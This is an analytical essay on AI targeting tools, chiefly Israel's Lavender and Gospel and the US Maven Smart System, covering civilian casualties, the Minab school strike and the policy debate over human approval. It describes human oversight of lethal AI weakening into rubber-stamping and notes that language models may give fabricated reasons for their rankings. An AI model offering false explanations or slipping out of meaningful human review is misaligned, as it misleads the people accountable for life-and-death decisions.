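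The pace of the strikes suggests that software mattered most for keeping the campaign going. The first 1,500 targets amount to about 750 a day, compared with an average of roughly 430 over the 35 days. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that AI then refilled the depleted target list, which let the campaign continue without interruption. The opening strikes may also have relied on AI, though, because the military had been using Gospel since 2021.

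Shereshevsky sets accuracy aside to isolate the effect of scale. In Gaza, scale and accuracy were linked because officers got more targets partly by lowering Lavender's threshold. The additional targets were therefore less likely to be militants, and some of the attacks were less likely to be lawful. His argument fits best where software finds real military sites that analysts would have missed, which is closer to what Gospel was built to do.

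One of his proposed remedies is a set of fixed numerical limits. The law would presume a strike illegal if it relied on such software and would kill more civilians than the limit allowed. This proposal is compatible with Dorsey's criticism of a similar-looking practice if a limit can only forbid strikes and commanders must still judge every strike below it. In a war like the one B. described, officers under pressure to find targets might still come to treat the limit as permission.

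### What the testimony leaves open

The newest accounts come from *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Szor (2026) that opened at the Venice film festival in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he listened to families going about their lives before he cleared strikes on them. Some of this testimony had already appeared in investigations by +972 and the Guardian, so the 24 soldiers can't all be counted as new witnesses. Outsiders also can't tell whether any of the Post's sources had spoken to +972, so those two investigations may not be fully independent either.

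Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film treats a partial view of the targeting process as the whole. He writes that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs to decisions that other people made. This objection is fair for claims about what commanders knew or how often they refused, but it is weaker against officers' accounts of their own work, such as checking only a voice or adding 1,200 names to a tracking list.

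The witnesses also disagree about timing. E., an intelligence officer, told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other sources said the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and one said tens of thousands of people went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, the military may have relied fully on Lavender's list for only a small part of that bombing.

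According to UN figures cited by +972, 6,120 of those killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the officers' description of strikes on homes, but it doesn't show whether Lavender, Gospel or a human analyst nominated each house.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the reports without full access to the military's systems. Any logs the systems kept could show when officers changed the threshold, how long each review took and how many nominations reviewers and commanders rejected. They would not show how many of the dead were militants. To find that out, investigators would have to establish who was in each house and what they had been doing, and many of the people who could tell them died in the strikes.

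## Maven in American strikes from Somalia to Iran

American forces began using AI to look for targets in December 2017, almost six years before the war in Gaza. The programme, Project Maven, started as a way to search drone video. American commanders now plan strikes with its successor, the Maven Smart System, and they relied on it when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers have said much less publicly about individual approvals than Israeli officers said about Lavender, so most of the evidence comes from official totals, outside counts of the dead and leaks from one investigation.

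### From sensor feed to strike order

Analysts in 2017 typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, Stanley (2026) recalls in *Written Statement for the Record*, his May testimony to Congress as the Pentagon's AI chief. Maven's engineers thought software could watch the feeds and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Stanley writes that they were right, but that analysts still had to work across PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens, so the team began rebuilding the whole process. Google worked on the early project but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over, according to Defense One (2026).

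Stanley described the current system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Drawing largely on his talk, the Arms Control Association gives roughly this sequence:

1. Maven combines the incoming feeds into one picture of the battlefield.
2. A user selects a target on the screen.
3. The software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and drafts courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
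4. The user chooses one and sends it for action from the same program.
5. After the strike, the software reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

Jack Shanahan, a former senior Air Force officer who worked on Project Maven in its early days, summed up a video of Stanley's demonstration as "right-click to kill". He was speaking about three months into the war at *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel. Another panellist, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, counted four clicks and compared the program to software businesses use to keep track of customers.

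By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Using one program prevents many copying mistakes. But when a target had to pass between several systems, someone handled it at each transfer and might have asked about it. A military that removes those transfers loses some unplanned checks and may need to add planned ones.

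Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. The Arms Control Association reports that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven against Iran. Shanahan said Maven's core is still computer vision that detects, classifies and tracks objects. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from this work after a dispute over terms of use, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

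A language model's ranking is harder to examine than the weighted scores described earlier, because it shows no weights that an analyst could change, and the reasons the model gives may be fabricated. Shanahan would have preferred a period of experimentation before anyone used such models in combat, and he wasn't convinced that the Pentagon had independently evaluated them first. He allowed that staff might be using the models for mundane work such as drafting orders, but he was more worried about their use in ranking targets and developing courses of action.

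### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The claim that 20 people using Maven matched the 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps first tried the system in August 2020, with little success. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, before the exercises that other accounts cite.

The comparison measures how many people the process needs. It doesn't measure whether the 20 chose better or worse targets than the 2,000, or how many civilians their choices would have put at risk. Some of the reduction in staff may also come from other equipment that improved over those two decades.

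The result may not carry over to a campaign like the one against Iran, either. The corps sped up artillery and missile fires, whereas much of the Iran campaign depended on aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that air strikes are significantly more complex to plan, and that software could achieve a similar saving there in future.

Official claims about speed are less precise. Stanley's testimony credits Maven and a second data platform with compressing targeting "from days into seconds". A page later, it describes the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region as falling "from weeks to hours". These figures may refer to different tasks, but the testimony doesn't define when either task starts or ends.

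### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't easily compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, instead compares the two years before Maven arrived at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with the two years after. It covers the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in Somalia and the civilians they reportedly killed. The first three rows below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

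| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19.

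Even the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 9 in 64 to just over 31 in 153, is uncertain. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in five. The number of strikes more than doubled, which is much less likely to be due to chance, and Bot Mutiny notes that more strikes would fit Maven's aim of finding more targets faster.

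The main rival explanation is that the rules for strikes changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without Maven.

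The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so those months count towards the "before" period. A better comparison would be between March to November 2017 and the same months of 2018, because the rules were similar in both periods. However, there would be fewer strikes to compare, and other changes could still affect the results.

The death counts also have problems. The investigation's figures for the two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That minimum includes only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair, so the investigation probably includes weaker allegations or uses records that Airwars has since revised. Hiiraan Online adds that Airwars' broad criteria help it catch covert American strikes but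 can also lead it to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. These faults would distort the comparison only if they affected one period more than the other. Official figures are hardly a better guide, since US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in the entire campaign.

Maven's early software was unreliable. Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

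The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), gets the order of events right but could lead readers to assume that AI caused the increase. The investigation found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, a more modest conclusion that is easier to defend. This finding is a fair challenge to Palantir, which told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

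### The vehicle at Barisha

Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven's part is much clearer. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of their surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

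A man named Barakat was in the vehicle. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly reported a vehicle. The commander had to judge who was inside, at night and in the middle of a raid. In most of the cases described so far, software limits a decision by leaving something out, but at Barisha it added a possible target. Nobody had seen the vehicle, so without the alert the commander would probably not have attacked it. An alert like this can save soldiers' lives when the vehicle is carrying fighters, so switching the detector off isn't an obvious remedy. But identifying the people in a vehicle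 can take much longer than the seconds needed to detect it.

### The Iran campaign in numbers

Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). After ten days, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the American total above 5,000, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The pace below is calculated as if each round number were exact.

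| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 10 | 4,000 | 440 |
| Days 11 to 38 | 8,000 | 290 |

The American campaign in Iran averaged about 340 targets a day over its 38 days, compared with about 430 a day in the Israeli army's figures for its first 35 days in Gaza. The two militaries may count targets differently, but these totals don't support Feldstein's statement to the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the pace in Iran was unmatched.

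He also described the 13,000 as strikes conducted with AI assistance. That could mean that Maven found a target or that it displayed one analysts had found years earlier. Stanley testified that Maven and the second platform "enabled" the strikes, which could also mean either. A breakdown by who or what first nominated each target would be far more informative than the total.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot," and on what not to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He didn't name any AI system. His statement covers only the last step, so it would be true no matter how much of the earlier work software had done.

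DefenseScoop also writes that President Trump reportedly said the same day that there was "practically nothing left to target". He may have been exaggerating, since American forces had struck about 5,500 targets by then and struck some 7,500 more in the next four weeks.

### Why hours divided by targets is not review time

Feldstein estimated that approving a thousand strikes in a day, one after another, would leave about seventy seconds for each decision. The correct figure is 86 seconds. That pace would be alarming if one person had reviewed every target and the target list had been empty that morning.

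Armies distinguish *deliberate targets*, which staffs find and check in advance, from *dynamic targets*, which turn up during operations. A planned campaign can open with a long list of deliberate targets that staffs have spent months or years preparing, so the time for reviewing them isn't limited to the first 24 hours. Several people can also review different targets at once.

Suppose that staffs had prepared 900 of the 1,000 targets beforehand and spent two hours checking each, then found the other 100 that day and spent three minutes on each. The average review would last about 108 minutes, but this figure would be misleading too, because 100 of the reviews were far shorter.

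Shanahan said that approving a dynamic target can take "single-digit minutes", with a senior commander deciding whether to strike. In his experience, every American campaign exhausts its list of deliberate targets in about two weeks, and commanders then start hearing demands for more. He worries about rubber-stamping at that point, especially now that software can supply the extra targets. The third and fourth weeks of the Iran campaign may therefore show more about hurried approval than the first day does, even though there were far fewer strikes per day in those weeks.

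He also questioned why so many targets were needed, since a commander might need only ten if they were the right ones. Feldstein made a point similar to O'Connor's, saying that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the campaign began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Those strikes aren't evidence that Maven chose bad targets, but as in Gaza, approving strikes one at a time wouldn't have shown whether the whole list served its purpose.

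### The school in Minab

Even carefully prepared deliberate targets can still be based on outdated data. About an hour after the bombing began on the first morning of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran.

Sources differ on how many people died. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, including scores of children, and an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 civilian deaths. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reported more than 150 dead, including 120 children. According to Egypt Independent, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, or 182 people in all. Most of these totals are minimums, so they don't contradict each other, but the counts of children are hard to reconcile.

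The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Just Security reports that experts who examined images of the fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and that video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door the same day. The United States is the only country in the fighting known to have Tomahawks. Michigan Public reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation.

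The school building had once been part of the base, which belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that the school was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Futurism. American target records had apparently not been updated. Just Security reports a preliminary finding that the targeting error was caused by outdated coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which classifies such sites.

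Reviewers might not have caught the mistake by looking at a recent photograph alone. Shanahan thought the newest image could have looked much like the previous one. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite images did show new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. Public sources also showed a school there.

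The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the American military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and describes flaws in the target databases. If so, someone in the military had identified the school, but the information didn't reach the people who approved the strike. They would have been deciding whether to attack a naval base, and could have reviewed that proposal conscientiously without ever considering a school.

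The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. In July, an official said their release was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress called for the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

### Whether AI had a part in it

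As of July, the public evidence did not establish that AI selected the school. Officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was probably "human error in wartime" and not the result of new technology, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. While the investigation was open, Central Command declined to tell the Inquirer whether AI had a role. Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had then verified it.

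Shanahan also doubted that AI was the root cause. He assumed the site was a deliberate target from an existing database, though he stressed that he had few facts and was relying on 36 years of experience. According to the Arms Control Association's article, the preliminary assessment found that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but the article also calls AI's role unclear and human error the most likely cause.

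Human error and AI error may not be separate explanations for the mistake. An old record that labels a school as a naval base can mislead an analyst as easily as a program. Even if Maven didn't nominate the school, it might have displayed the wrong label, proposed the missile, or made it practical to strike so many targets from old database entries in a day that nobody had time to recheck them all. The last possibility would fit the officials' account of human error, but it remains a hypothesis. Investigators could test it by finding out when a team last checked the site and how many other targets that team had to handle.

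Software might have prevented the strike. Shanahan suggested that AI could have flagged that Google Maps showed a school at the location. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want such automated checks, and that the Pentagon has since announced an AI initiative in that direction. Palantir had already demonstrated its Collateral Concern Check, which searches for schools around a proposed target, eight months before the war. It would have produced a warning only if one of the data sets that planners chose listed the school. The investigators' report would be more useful if it included whether anyone ran such a check on this site.

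### The evidence given to Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up these questions in the House of Representatives at a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The hearing notice covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools, and included the question of whether existing law was sufficient. The witnesses were Feldstein, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

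Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The records from Minab would support part of that argument even if AI had no role there, because sound approval depends on accurate information. None of the listed witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was better suited to examining the general argument than to establishing what Maven had done in Iran.

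The Pentagon had presented its own case to a different House panel in May. Stanley testified that AI-enabled warfare works and that the question now was how to extend it from Maven's 50,000 users to more than three million people across the department. As evidence, Stanley cited the number of targets struck, the growth in users and data, and the time saved, but gave no error rate and did not mention Minab.

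Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he didn't know the error rate in Iran, and that the figure was either classified or nobody had calculated it. Shanahan agreed that the Pentagon needed one, and called for a comparison of people alone, software alone and the two together. The comparison would need to include deliberate targets as well as dynamic ones. Testing only the targets that software discovered during the war would leave out Minab, the campaign's most notorious mistake, if Shanahan is right about where that target came from.

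## What law and policy require of the human who approves

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" goes further than the main American policy on autonomous weapons, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The law of armed conflict doesn't explicitly require this either. It places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they need certain information to carry out those duties.

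### Duties in the law of armed conflict

Anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack must assess its lawfulness under three principles, as Villar explains in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality is the ban on excessive civilian harm discussed earlier. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the fullest written version of these rules. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept many of its rules as binding customary law.

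| Duty | Question for the person deciding | Information needed | Earlier step that may remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this person or object a lawful target now? | What the person is doing, or how people use the building today | Scoring and summarising |
| Proportionality | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | Who is nearby, and what the strike would achieve | Civilian estimates and fixed casualty limits |
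| Precautions: checking | Has everything feasible been done to verify the target? | The sources, their age, and any evidence against the nomination | Combining sources |
| Precautions: choosing | Would another weapon, time or target endanger fewer civilians? | The alternatives, including discarded ones | Weapon matching, positioning and ranking |

The last duty depends most on options that software may have left out. Under the Protocol, if several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. An approver who receives one nomination at a time can't make that comparison. The United States has disputed that this rule binds countries outside the treaty.

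The duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, which states usually understand as what is practicable in the circumstances. If the only aircraft overhead carries a large bomb, using a smaller one may not be feasible, and the approver may have no duty to do so. Removing options before approval can therefore reduce the approver's legal duties as well as their choices.

Military lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who bombs a school because target records list it as a naval base, as may have happened at Minab, might have acted lawfully unless a further check was feasible. But planners also have a legal duty to check targets, so an investigation can examine their work as well as the final approval. When software takes over that work, it is less clear who must check the target.

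*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines this problem through Israel's reported use of such software since October 2023. Dorsey and Bo reject the common assumption that decision-support systems are benign because they only assist people. They argue that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement" in decisions that matter legally. Their evidence about Gaza depends on disputed accounts, but their legal point holds even if the Israeli military's account is correct, because the duty to verify a target applies well before a commander sees it.

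Villar goes further by distinguishing human control, meaning that a person can step in, from human judgement, meaning that the person can work out whether an attack is lawful. An operator with a button to approve or reject an attack has control but may be unable to judge whether it is lawful. One of her examples is a civilian who takes part in the fighting and loses legal protection only while doing so. Deciding whether such a person has lost protection requires knowing what they are doing at the time, which a score based on months of phone records can't show. Many armies treat members of organised armed groups as targetable at any time, so the question for those people is whether they are members. That is closer to what Lavender estimated, although the software still relied on indirect signs of membership.

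She objects to software that generates targets itself, because the operator then receives a finished conclusion without the context that gives the data meaning. She does not object to software that displays information and leaves people to decide who or what is a target. This division seems too sharp, since human staffs also give commanders finished nominations, and some software lets approvers open the evidence behind a target. Her argument is strongest where approvers can't see that evidence or have no time to read it.

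### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current public version took effect on 25 January 2023 and was the first major update since 2012, according to *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition by Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original.

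That standard concerns the use of force in general, so a commander could meet it by choosing a weapon, an area and a type of target, and then letting the weapon find the individual targets. The directive also doesn't define "appropriate". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on circumstances such as what the weapon does, how much time there is to engage and how the weapon might fail. This defence is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack can't give each decision the time that a planned strike on a building allows. But the vagueness also leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for showing that a particular level was too low.

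According to the legal site Lawfare, the directive sets out when a weapon system has enough autonomy to need an extra review by senior officials, but it neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of weapon. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots.

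A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need".

Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one in the directive. One told the Washington news site NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is hard to reconcile with the Patriot's auto-fire mode. "Critical" is also open to interpretation. Approving a strike is presumably critical, but the official didn't say whether setting the confidence threshold used to identify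 the target is too.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One of its examples is a "particular formation of enemy tanks". In Tan's scenario, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones hit an unlawful one.

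The directive doesn't cover software that only analyses intelligence, nominates targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Under this policy, a drone that picks its own target may therefore need approval from some of the most senior officials in the Pentagon, while a program that recommends thousands of targets to a tired officer does not.

### Proposals for the rewrite

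In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain the public standard.

Parts of the memorandum apply to all AI that national security agencies adopt, including decision-support systems. It requires this AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. These requirements apply in a general way to the steps before approval, because an unreliable target-ranking program would not meet them. It also ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems. But the memorandum does not specify what an approver must see or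 know before authorising an attack.

The speed of the rewrite worried some Democrats. In a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth a week after the order, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right about weapons that might hit the soldiers using them, but his argument is less reassuring about target lists, because errors in those mostly harm other people.

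Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the new version to cover decision-support systems. They make four proposals:

- For each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, the military would name one person in the chain of command as accountable.
- Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
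- The software would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning.
- Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", much as they already review new weapons.

Naming an accountable person would give that person a strong reason to ask questions, but not the information needed to answer them. If a commander can't find out that a building's record is ten years old, naming the commander as accountable may mainly determine who takes the blame.

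Reviewing each target at each stage is the most ambitious of the four, and its value depends on what evidence the reviewers use. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer who relied on the same phone records as the software approved every false target. Three more reviewers who weighed the same records in the same way would do no better. A useful rule would require at least one review to draw on separate evidence. It would also have to cover more than the nominated targets, because reviewing only those can't reveal a plan the software discarded.

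Logs could fill some of that gap if they recorded discarded options and changes to the threshold. Records of reasoning are less reliable, because language models can produce false explanations for their outputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways seem aware of this, since they want the Pentagon to buy systems whose reasoning records are faithful and whose makers disclose any limits on how well people can interpret them.

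Tan prefers to keep the directive's basic approach and clarify its definitions. He argues that the Pentagon should explain how tightly an operator must define a target group and where AI agents that propose courses of action fit in those definitions. He worries that officials, companies and legislators use the same words for different things, and that voters can't judge a policy whose terms nobody agrees on. Clarifying the definitions would be quicker than writing rules for every kind of planning software. The same platform may draft ammunition orders and rank targets, so a rule broad enough to cover everything that influences an attack would also cover a great deal of routine staff work. But a clearer definition changes little unless some duty comes with it, because telling commanders that a program is a decision-support system doesn't help them question its list of targets.

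A third proposal would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that lethal decisions are moving from the drone to the software that directs it. Their definition would cover any "agent", whether inside a munition or running as command software, that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. They favour autonomy and want the United States to build such software faster.

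Bondar and Mande's definition would close a loophole in which a program assigns targets to a hundred simple drones and nobody counts the program as part of a weapon. It would still leave out Maven whenever a person has to approve the strike. They also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and could include a program that only nominates targets. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions, and the choice would matter a great deal to the approver.

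### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, also fought publicly over where to draw the line. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology company. It blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

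The government's position has some merit. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for using AI lawfully belongs to the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Soldiers who rely on a tool in battle also need to know that a company can't switch it off. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

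Directive 3000.09 bans no type of weapon, so a fully autonomous weapon that passed its reviews could count as a "lawful" use. Anthropic was therefore asking for a limit that American policy didn't already contain. As a side effect of the vendor rule, a company that discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model might need the government's approval before making a major repair.

Villar objects that Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. The ban suggests that a person's authorisation is the central safeguard, but that person may have no way to judge the targets they approve. In the war with Iran, for example, Central Command used Claude through Maven, which can list and rank targets. The ban did not apply because people made the final decisions.

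The line still has a purpose. An autonomous weapon can kill without anyone believing its output, which is a good reason to treat it separately. A line around decision support would also be harder to draw, since it would have to separate ranking targets from tidying up a written order. But Villar is right that the dispute was about the last step, and winning it would not have changed how targets got onto the list.

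Even the narrower line is hard for a company to enforce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of the company's most important safety principles. OpenAI planned to rely partly on classifiers, which are programs that screen how people use a model. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source who told The Verge that these classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and couldn't block an action that the government considered legal. If a company can't tell whether anyone reviewed a strike, it also can't tell whether the reviewer had enough information. Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about what the Pentagon does with its technology.

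### The UN definition

Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons for well over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Tan writes that the UN set a 2026 target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. A group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025, and by July 2026 the main goals had not been met, partly because governments disagree about definitions.

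The latest working description of a lethal autonomous weapon, quoted by Villar, covers any "integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved in those steps, so it isn't limited to a single drone or missile. If command software and its drones count as one such combination, the description could cover much of what Bondar and Mande want to include. It doesn't cover Lavender or Maven where a person approves the attack, even if that person adds little. A treaty based on this description would cover the steps before an attack only when no human decision followed them.

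Governments also disagree about how to describe the human's role. Some accept "sufficient" or "appropriate" involvement, while others want "meaningful human control". An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word "meaningful" the debate's weak point because it is vague and contentious, and suggests "mindful" control instead, to stress deliberate and conscious judgement.

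The new word, "mindful", might help with an officer who approves targets by reflex, but it helps much less with one who thinks hard about a misleading file. A mindful approver may still not know that the software dropped a safer plan. An agreement would therefore do more if it listed the information that approvers must receive. Negotiators might find such a list easier to agree on than that word, although militaries would probably resist revealing how their systems work.

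### Congress and the new command

A Senate draft comes closer than the other American rules discussed here to covering the steps before human approval. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reports that the framework would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection.

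The record-keeping rule matters most for narrowing, if the final definitions cover decision-support systems. Investigators could use the records to find out why a building was on a list and who last changed its entry. Another provision would create a database of failures and near misses. The near misses would include bad nominations that reviewers caught, which researchers need in order to learn how often reviewers catch them.

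NOTUS adds that the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. This would extend the standard to a step before approval, but the bill doesn't specify what that judgement involves. A planner who glances at three AI-generated courses of action and forwards them all might satisfy that requirement.

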